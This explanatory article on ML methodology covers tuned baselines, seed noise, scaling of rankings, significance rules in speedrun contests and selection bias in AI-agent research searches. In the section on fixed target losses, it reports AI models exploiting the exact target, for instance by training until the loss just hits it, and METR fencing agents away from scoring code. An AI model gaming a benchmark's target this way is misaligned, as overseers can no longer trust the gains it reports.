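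A similar correction occurred in research on graphs, which represent data as nodes and connections, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In message-passing networks, each node exchanges information with its neighbours, while graph Transformers can use attention across the whole graph. *Long Range Graph Benchmark* (Dwivedi, Rampášek and colleagues, 2022) introduced five datasets meant to require information from distant nodes, and reported that graph Transformers did much better on them than message-passing networks.

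In *Where Did the Gap Go?*, Tönshoff, Ritzert and colleagues (2023) tuned three message-passing networks and a graph Transformer called GPS in the same way, within the benchmark's limit of 500,000 weights. *Tune the Baseline First* defines "survival" as the difference between two models with tuning divided by the difference without it, so 100% means that tuning leaves the difference unchanged. The table shows the survival of GPS's lead over the best message-passing network.

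| Dataset | Published lead of GPS | Lead after tuning | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peptides-func (precision, in points) | 4.7 | −3.3 | None; the order reversed |
| Peptides-struct (reduction in error) | 0.086 | −0.005 | None; the lead disappeared |
| PascalVOC-SP (F1 score, in points) | 8.8 | 5.6 | 64% |
| COCO-SP (F1 score, in points) | 7.7 | 9.6 | 125% |

Retuning therefore refuted the claim for the peptide datasets and supported it for the two image datasets. The new image results also reflect a correction to the inputs. Earlier studies had not rescaled input features of very different magnitudes, and all the methods improved with rescaling.

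On Peptides-struct, the prediction layer, which was outside the compared modules, explained almost the whole gap between the message-passing networks and the graph Transformer GPS. The benchmark's original models all used a single linear layer to predict the answer from the graph's final representation. With two layers, the message-passing networks caught up, while GPS barely changed. Using the same linear layer for every network had therefore held back only the message-passing networks. Tönshoff and colleagues suggest that this is because a graph Transformer can already process information about the whole graph in its feed-forward layers.

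### Learning rates for larger models

Tuning both variants at full size often takes too much compute, so researchers tune small models and reuse the settings. This can fail because the best learning rate depends on width, the number of values that represent each token. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), the best rate was 0.003 for a model with 5 million parameters and 0.001 for one with 314 million. If the rate is kept fixed, a module could seem to lose its benefit in larger models only because the rate no longer suits them.

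Maximal update parametrisation (μP) adjusts the learning rate and initialisation for a network's width. Suppose a layer output is a weighted sum of n inputs, and the optimiser changes each weight by about the learning rate η. If these changes all push the output in the same direction, it moves by about ηn. Doubling the width then doubles the effect of an update, so μP halves the learning rate for such layers. It has corresponding rules for the initial weights and other parts of the network.

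*Tensor Programs V* (2022) found that with these rules, the best learning rate stayed nearly the same across Transformers of different widths, whereas it shifted with standard rules. According to *σTransfer* (2026), the method carried settings from a 40-million-parameter model to one with 6.7 billion, using a search that took about 7% of the compute of one large training run. With a search that small, researchers could tune the baseline and the new variant separately and then train each once at full size.

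But the rules may not cover a new module. *Maximal Update Parametrization and Zero-Shot Hyperparameter Transfer for Fourier Neural Operators* (2025) had to derive new rules for networks whose compute grows with both their width and the number of frequencies they process. If researchers use μP for both a baseline it fits and a module it doesn't, the comparison at larger scale will again favour the baseline.

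Some recent papers tune one architecture and reuse its settings for another. *ArchSpace* tuned the learning rate and batch size of a one-billion-parameter model based on Qwen3.5, then used the same recipe to train one based on OLMo3. The paper reports this, but its scores don't establish which architecture would be better if both were tuned equally. Even for the tuned model, the recipe with the lowest validation loss was not the one with the best task scores.

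### A tuned comparison at 8 billion parameters

Allen-Zhu's study of Canon layers is one of the largest recent comparisons with tuned baselines, covering 64 language models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. Canon layers add to each token's vector a weighted sum of that vector and those of the three preceding tokens. A run at the largest size cost about $100,000, so Allen-Zhu varied the learning rate and kept the seed fixed.

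The Transformer comparison covered three model sizes trained on one trillion tokens, plus the smallest size trained on two trillion. In each of these four settings, models with and without Canon were trained at two learning rates. The worse run with Canon always scored higher than the better run without it, by 0.6 to 1.3 points on average across 13 tasks. If Canon made no difference, this would happen one time in six in a single setting, and one time in 1,296 in all four if the settings were independent. The settings share a seed and much else, so the true probability is higher, but the result does not depend on one lucky learning rate.

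The improved variant also used a different position encoding, so the gain can only be attributed to the two changes together. In an earlier study of models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, Canon showed no clear gain, and most differences between carefully tuned architectures disappeared. The larger study used better data and at least ten times as many tokens, and Allen-Zhu does not claim to know which made the gain visible.

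### Code, numerical precision and pretrained backbones

The quality of the code can decide a comparison at equal training time. Allen-Zhu's first implementation of Canon slowed the two halves of a training step by 12% and 14%. A later version reduced the slowdown to 2–3% by using fused kernels, which combine several operations on the graphics processor and avoid storing intermediate results. New modules rarely have code as well optimised as attention's, so a slow first version may be little evidence that the design itself is slow.

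Numerical precision affects scores too. Allen-Zhu evaluated the same checkpoints with two programs that used 16-bit numbers differently, and the scores could differ by a few tenths of a point. This gap is as large as some differences between architectures, so each comparison used only one program.

Errors in evaluation code can change how architectures rank. One dataset in the graph benchmark tests whether a network ranks true connections above false ones. The benchmark's description excludes other true connections from the ranking, but Tönshoff and colleagues found that the code included them. Correcting this raised scores by about 3 points without retraining any network. Leaving out connections from a node to itself as well added about 10 points and moved GPS slightly ahead of the message-passing networks.

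A pretrained backbone gives the original module an advantage that is easier to miss. If researchers train a network with attention and then replace some of its attention layers, the remaining layers are already adapted to attention's outputs. The new module must learn to produce similar outputs, or the other layers must adapt to it. A poor result shows that the module is a bad replacement in that network, but it might still work well in one trained from scratch. A useful control is to reset the original attention layers to random weights and retrain them for the same number of steps as the new module.

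### Removing a module, replacing it and combining it

Researchers often estimate a component's value by removing it (ablation), but replacing it can give a very different answer. Melis and colleagues tested both approaches on variational dropout, which applies dropout to a recurrent network's memory. They used recurrent dropout, a related method, as the replacement. The table gives perplexities on Penn Treebank.

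| Network | Variational dropout | Removed | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHN, 10 million weights | 63.5 | 71.7 | 63.0 |
| RHN, 24 million weights | 62.2 | 71.7 | 61.0 |
| LSTM, one layer, 10 million weights | 59.6 | 61.2 | 60.6 |
| LSTM, four layers, 24 million weights | 58.3 | 64.5 | 62.9 |

In the larger RHN, removing variational dropout worsens perplexity by 9.5, while replacing it improves perplexity by 1.2. The network needs some dropout of this kind, but not this particular version, which would look indispensable if a paper tested only its removal. The effect of removing it also depends on the rest of the network, since the one-layer LSTM's perplexity worsens by only 1.6.

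Interactions between modules can be measured by testing two changes separately and together. Let s₀₀ be the score with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the scores with one change each, and s₁₁ the score with both. The interaction is:

s₁₁ − s₁₀ − s₀₁ + s₀₀

If the interaction between two changes is zero, each adds the same amount whether or not the other is present. If two modules do the same job, the interaction is negative. Each then looks useful when researchers add it alone but nearly useless when they remove it from a network that has both.

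The table uses Allen-Zhu's results as an example. It shows the lead of an improved GDN over a similarly improved GLA on the 13-task average, with and without additional Canon layers.

| Parameters | GDN's lead without Canon | GDN's lead with Canon | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 1.1 points | −0.3 | −1.4 |
| 3 billion | 0.7 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| 8 billion | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

Allen-Zhu concludes that GDN's more complicated memory mostly helps by mixing information between neighbouring tokens, which Canon does directly. The results at the two smaller sizes fit this explanation well. At 8 billion parameters, the interaction of 0.2 points is too small to interpret without repeated seeds, and GDN with Canon still led by a point on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The training losses are stronger evidence at that size, because the two modules' curves nearly coincided when Canon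 was added and stayed apart without it.

Swapping a single module measures its effect only in combination with the other modules in the backbone. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, since ten optional modules allow 1,024 networks, but researchers can still test the pairs whose functions are most likely to overlap. For a new recurrent module, that would mean repeating the comparison in a backbone where both variants have another way to mix neighbouring tokens that uses little compute.

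## Small gains tested again: more seeds, larger models and other metrics

When researchers repeat a comparison with new seeds or a larger model, some small gains disappear and others survive. In one 2026 paper, a lead that lasted through a whole training run reversed with two other seeds. In the same year, a change to attention reduced training time by less than 1%, and the saving held up over ten runs on one machine and eleven on another. To judge a small gain, a reader needs to know how many runs support it and whether the researchers selected it using those same runs.

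### A lead at thirty checkpoints

*Three-Phase Transformer* divides each token's vector into N equal groups and adds a layer that rotates pairs of numbers in each group by learned angles. With N = 3, the groups share their angles, apart from fixed offsets of 120 degrees. With N = 1, every pair has its own angle, which adds 3,072 parameters to a model of 123 million.

The paper first compared the two variants with seed 42, and N = 3 scored better at all 30 checkpoints. N = 1 then did better with each of the two seeds added later. The table gives the final perplexities.

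| Seed | N = 3 | N = 1 | Better variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 16.06 | 16.17 | N = 3, by 0.10 |
| 1 | 16.24 | 16.11 | N = 1, by 0.13 |
| 100 | 16.21 | 16.01 | N = 1, by 0.21 |
| Mean | 16.17 | 16.09 | N = 1, by 0.08 |

The 30 checkpoints all come from the same two runs, so they share the effects of the seeds and are not independent tests. N = 3's lead at all 30 is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, in which case two equally good variants would produce that result about once in a billion experiments. One run can also stay ahead of others with the same architecture. Among the three N = 3 runs, seed 42 had the best score at all seven checkpoints that the paper lists, and among the three N = 1 runs, seed 100 did.

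The paper calls seed 42 an outlier because it was the best seed for N = 3 and the worst for N = 1. With only three seeds, this needs no special explanation, because the best seed for one variant would be the worst for the other a third of the time if their scores were unrelated. Both variants probably began with the same random weights, since the rotation angles start at fixed values, but their scores still did not rise and fall together.

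N = 1 has an average advantage of 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.28 based on an unpaired t-test. The paper therefore drops the claim that N = 3 is best at this size. A real difference in either direction could still exist.

The noise floor, here the SD across runs, has to come from a model of the same size. Five seeds at 5.5 million parameters had an SD of 0.046, which would make the 0.10 lead with seed 42 more than two SDs. But the three N = 3 runs at 123 million parameters had an SD of 0.095, so the lead was only about one SD.

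The paper's main claim rests on a much larger gap. With seed 42, the full design, which combines five changes, reached 16.06, while a standard Transformer reached 17.31. The standard Transformer ran only once. If its seed noise is the same as that of the three N = 3 runs, comparing it with them gives a p-value of about 0.01, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The baseline may still be at a disadvantage because it multiplies its initial token representations by about 28, a step the new design leaves out. In the small model, removing this step and a learned scale that had come to cancel it lowered the new design's perplexity by 3%. Running the baseline without the multiplier would show how much of its 7% deficit comes from the five changes.

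### Rankings that change with model size

*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures, including standard Transformers, convolutional networks and MLP-Mixers, and found that the best one can change with scale. A later survey, *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law* (2025), reports that the standard Transformer scales best overall, although other designs sometimes perform better at particular sizes.

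The rotation layer may be a small example of a gain that depends on model size. With 5.5 million parameters and seed 42, N = 1 beat N = 3 by 0.27, or by 0.22 if the five-seed mean is used for N = 3. That is more than four times the noise floor. At 123 million parameters, the advantage was no longer detectable. The training text also changed, from simple stories to Wikipedia articles, so size is not the only possible cause. In the 2026 Transformer study by Zhao and colleagues, the ranking of modules also changed between 1.2 and 3 billion parameters, but most of those scores came from single runs.

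Rankings can also depend on the length of training, though this is easy to overstate. *Three-Phase Transformer* reports that normalising each group separately worsened perplexity by an average of 1.91 after 2,000 steps but improved it slightly after 20,000. The average covers 32 pairs of networks, many of which contained other harmful changes, and only two of these pairs continued to 20,000 steps. In those two, the effect went from at most 0.07 worse to 0.02 better, which could easily be noise.

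Researchers often train each architecture at several sizes and fit a curve to the losses. Suppose A has a loss of 3.20 at 100 million parameters and 2.90 at one billion, while B has 3.23 and 2.91. B's deficit shrinks from 0.03 to 0.01 as the models grow tenfold. If it keeps shrinking by 0.02 per tenfold increase, it reaches zero after another half of a tenfold step:

1 billion × 10^(0.01/0.02) ≈ 3.2 billion parameters

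The answer depends on the assumed curve. If each loss follows a power law, L = c × N^(−b), where N is now the number of parameters, the curves through the same points cross at 3.8 billion parameters.

Seed noise affects the estimated crossing far more than the choice of curve does. If each loss comes from one run and has an SD of 0.007, close to the values measured for a 300-million-parameter model in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, the gap at each size has an SD of about 0.01. The straight-line estimate of the crossing would be 100 billion parameters if the measured gap at one billion parameters had been one SD larger, and one billion if it had been one SD smaller.

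The 0.02 change in the gap has an SD of 0.014, so the data are also compatible with curves that never cross. Ten seeds per variant at each size would narrow the range, with a one-SD error placing the crossing between about 2 and 6 billion parameters. A claim that a module will do better at a larger size therefore needs more seeds than a claim that it does better at the size tested, because it is harder to measure how the gap changes with size than to measure the gap at one size.

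### Speed contests with a significance rule

In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a language model with about 124 million parameters to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight GPUs. They may change the architecture, optimiser and schedule, but not the underlying text. According to METR (2026), 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026 cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes.

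Jordan (2024), *Modded-NanoGPT*, gives the speedrun's rules. The February 2025 version requires a new record to have a mean loss of at most 3.28, with enough runs to show this at p < 0.01. The test compares the runs' mean loss with a fixed target, so noise in the previous record's loss does not matter. If the SD is 0.00105, ten runs must average about 0.0009 below the target, and three runs 0.0042 below. A run takes less than two minutes, so contestants can easily do ten.

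One record from May 2026 comes close to a module swap. djdumpling (2026), in *modded nanoGPT WR*, describes how three students changed the output of attention. The backbone adds this output to a list that already contains information about the current token. The students therefore subtracted part of the output that repeats the token's own value:

new output = y − tanh(α) × (y · v) × v

Here y is the attention output, v is the token's value scaled to length one, and α is a learned number for each attention head. Because α starts at zero, the modified network initially behaves exactly like the baseline. Training had failed to reach the target when the full amount was always subtracted in three layers. With the learned gate in six layers, it reached the target in 30 fewer steps. Each row of the table summarises ten runs.

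| Variant | Steps | Time | Loss (mean ± SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,440 | 80.40 s | 3.27941 ± 0.00145 |
| Baseline | 1,410 | 78.76 s | 3.28316 ± 0.00093 |
| With gate | 1,410 | 79.85 s | 3.27865 ± 0.00105 |

The new record's mean loss is 0.00135 below the target, or about four standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.0014. The post reports this p-value for the difference of 0.00076 between the new and old records' losses, but testing that difference gives about 0.2. The record is still valid, because the new variant only had to reach the target in less time.

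The module's own effect is clearest when both models train for the same number of steps. After 1,410 steps, the gate lowered the loss by 0.0045, about ten standard errors. But it also made training 1.09 seconds slower, enough time for the baseline to run about 20 more steps. Interpolating between the two baseline rows gives a baseline loss of 3.2807 at equal training time, which reduces the gain to about 0.002.

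The students had tried a couple of dozen ideas, so they might have picked one that did well by chance. They later ran the chosen variant 11 times on another machine and got a mean loss of 3.27890 with an SD of 0.00118. This result passes the significance rule again, with a p-value of about 0.006.

*94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* counts a method as a speed record only if its mean accuracy over repeated runs is at least 94%. The paper calculates that confirming a gain of 0.02 points takes 133 runs if the SD is 0.14. This calculation assumes the baseline's mean is known exactly, and it gives only about an even chance of detecting a true gain of that size. Detecting it 80% of the time when both variants' means are unknown takes about 600 runs of each. At 3.29 seconds per run, training both variants takes a little over an hour in total.

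A rule about loss or accuracy doesn't remove noise from the timing. In 2026, vineeth98 started a contest to fine-tune a language model to 57% accuracy on school mathematics problems. vineeth98 reruns each record three times with fresh seeds, but a reader pointed out that the reruns check accuracy, while the contest ranks entries by time. If the official time is the fastest of three runs, it is biased in the contestant's favour.

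To account for differences between machines, NanoGPT contestants time the old and new programs on the same machine and subtract the difference from the official record. In one case the official record was 86.10 seconds, but on the contestant's machine the old program took 86.74 seconds and the new one 86.22. The official record fell by the difference of 0.52 seconds, to 85.58. This makes each comparison fairer, but errors from many small differences accumulate in the official time.

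### Picking winners from hundreds of trials

An AI agent can propose a change, train the model, keep the change if the score improves and repeat this hundreds of times. In the students' speedrun experiments, the baseline's loss had an SD of about 0.0014 between runs. If an agent tested 650 useless changes once each against a precisely known baseline, the best would appear to lower the loss by about 0.0044, almost exactly the attention gate's gain at equal steps. Averaging eight runs of each change would reduce this false gain to about 0.0015.

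Selection exaggerates real gains too. Suppose the true gains of many changes follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ², and the measurement noise is normal with variance σ². The expected true gain of a change with measured gain g is then:

g × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If τ is 0.0005 and the agent runs each of 650 changes once, the winner's measured gain is about 0.0046, but its true gain is only about 0.0005. With eight runs per change, the winner's measured gain falls to about 0.0022, but its true gain rises to about 0.0011 because the agent selects a better change.

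An experiment that METR (2026) published in July shows this inflation. Six AI models tried to beat a speedrun record from March 2026, and each attempt could spend up to $10,000 on computing and model use. METR told the models to explore ideas with a few runs and confirm promising ones with eight. It then reran each apparently improved program at least 40 times.

The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. The gains of the two best models shrank to about 1% for GPT-5.5 and 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 had produced about 650 variants, mostly different combinations of a few settings. The winning variants mainly changed schedules, attention windows and data loading, so the experiment is better evidence about selecting variants than about new modules.

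Fresh runs give an unbiased estimate only if researchers don't use them to select again. If an agent retests 20 equally good finalists 40 times each and reports the best new mean, that mean is still too good by about 0.0004. The remaining bias is a tenth of the original inflation, and one more set of runs for the final winner would remove it.

New seeds also can't show whether a change just happens to suit the validation text. Checking that requires examples that weren't used in the search. METR kept agents away from the scoring code so they couldn't fake a loss, but they could still test as many variants as they liked on one fixed validation set. The speedrun measures loss on about 10 million tokens, so chance fit to the validation text probably has a small effect there.

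Searches that keep every apparent improvement can also accumulate harmful changes. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two coding agents made about 10,000 runs in a version of the speedrun that fixes the architecture and measures entries by steps to the target. Claude Code reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry.

An especially thorough round of pruning, which removed components one at a time and retuned some settings, improved the record by about 20 steps. Some components the agent had kept were making the result worse. They may have looked useful by chance, or they may have helped until later changes made them redundant.

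The agents also rejected ideas on weak evidence. They sometimes tested a new optimiser without first adjusting the learning rate, and Codex, the other agent, stopped some runs before the learning rate had fallen.

The outcome of a search is random, and each search provides only one observation of how well the search method works, even if it includes ten thousand training runs. Comparing two search methods therefore requires several complete searches with each. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 AI models made 153 attempts at the same optimiser contest, with several attempts per model.

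### What a fixed target loss leaves out

The speedrun measures how quickly a small model reaches a target loss, so it does not show whether a module would help a larger model or one that trains for longer. METR cites research by Gundlach and colleagues which found that the largest efficiency gains come from innovations whose benefits grow with scale. A contest at a single model size can't distinguish these innovations from ones that help only small models.

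Jordan agrees that some speedrun methods are unlikely to scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network. But he also reports that the speedrun program from October 2024, scaled up to 1.5 billion parameters, matched GPT-2's score on HellaSwag, a test of completing descriptions, for $233 instead of $576. This suggests that the program as a whole was useful beyond the contest, though it doesn't show which parts were responsible. The best-known part is Muon, an optimiser that Jordan and others developed for the speedrun and that was later used to train large models such as Kimi K2.

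Methods that would work elsewhere can also fail in a short contest. djdumpling reports that several new optimisers failed because they rely on slowly changing averages, which need more than the contest's roughly 1,500 steps to become useful. One of these optimisers averages over tens of thousands of steps. Most such failures never become public, because the official history lists only successful records.

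Contestants can also exploit the exact target loss. One of Claude Opus 4.8's changes continued training past the planned end of the schedule and stopped as soon as the loss reached the target of 3.28. GPT-5.5 froze part of the network when the loss came within about 0.001 of the target. Each change saved about half a percent of the time. The speedrun's maintainer rejected both as brittle, although he considered freezing weights late in training a reasonable idea in general. He would have accepted about 70% of the two models' ideas, but those ideas accounted for only 50% to 60% of the speed-up.

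### Detectable gains and useful gains

With enough runs, researchers can detect a gain of almost any size. With 600 runs of each variant, they can detect a 0.02-point improvement on CIFAR-10, but a single run of the better variant would beat a single run of the other only about 54% of the time. Bouthillier and colleagues suggest a threshold of 75% for a meaningful improvement.

Some contests therefore set a minimum gain as well as a significance level. The guide *record submissions*, for a contest to train a language model in under ten minutes, requires a loss improvement of at least 0.005 and a p-value below 0.01. The attention gate's gain of 0.0045 after the same number of steps would have been too small for that contest, although it was ten standard errors from zero.

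Converting a gain into training time often makes its value clearer. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* compares two ways of mirroring training images. The usual method mirrors a random selection of images in each pass, while the new one alternates between each image and its mirror image from one pass to the next. Across 400 runs with each method, the error rate of one 20-pass training setup averaged 6.26% with random mirroring and 6.13% with alternation.

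According to a curve fitted to longer runs, random mirroring would need about 25 passes to match alternation, which is only 0.13 points better. Alternation therefore saves about a fifth of the training and adds almost no computation.

A small drop in a language model's loss can also make an improvement look smaller than it is. In Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, an automated system lowered a small model's loss from 0.9372 to 0.9109 bits per byte. The reduction is less than 3%, but the improved program reached the old loss 1.3 times as fast.

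Even a smaller gain, such as the attention gate's, could be worth having on an expensive training run. The gate took about 15 lines of code and shortened training by 0.7%. METR estimates that human contributors to the speedrun spend roughly $2,500 worth of labour on each 1% improvement, so people already work for gains of about this size. The saving is worth almost nothing on an 80-second run, but if the same percentage carried over to a $10 million training run, it would save $70,000. It is uncertain whether the gain would carry over, and a developer could reasonably spend part of that sum on finding out.

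When two versions of a module have scores too close to tell apart, the choice can also be based on speed. In *Three-Phase Transformer*, N = 1 and N = 3 had statistically indistinguishable perplexities at 123 million parameters, but the N = 1 runs finished about 7% sooner. This is a good reason to choose N = 1 with the existing code. That code processes the three groups one after another, so a better implementation might remove the advantage.
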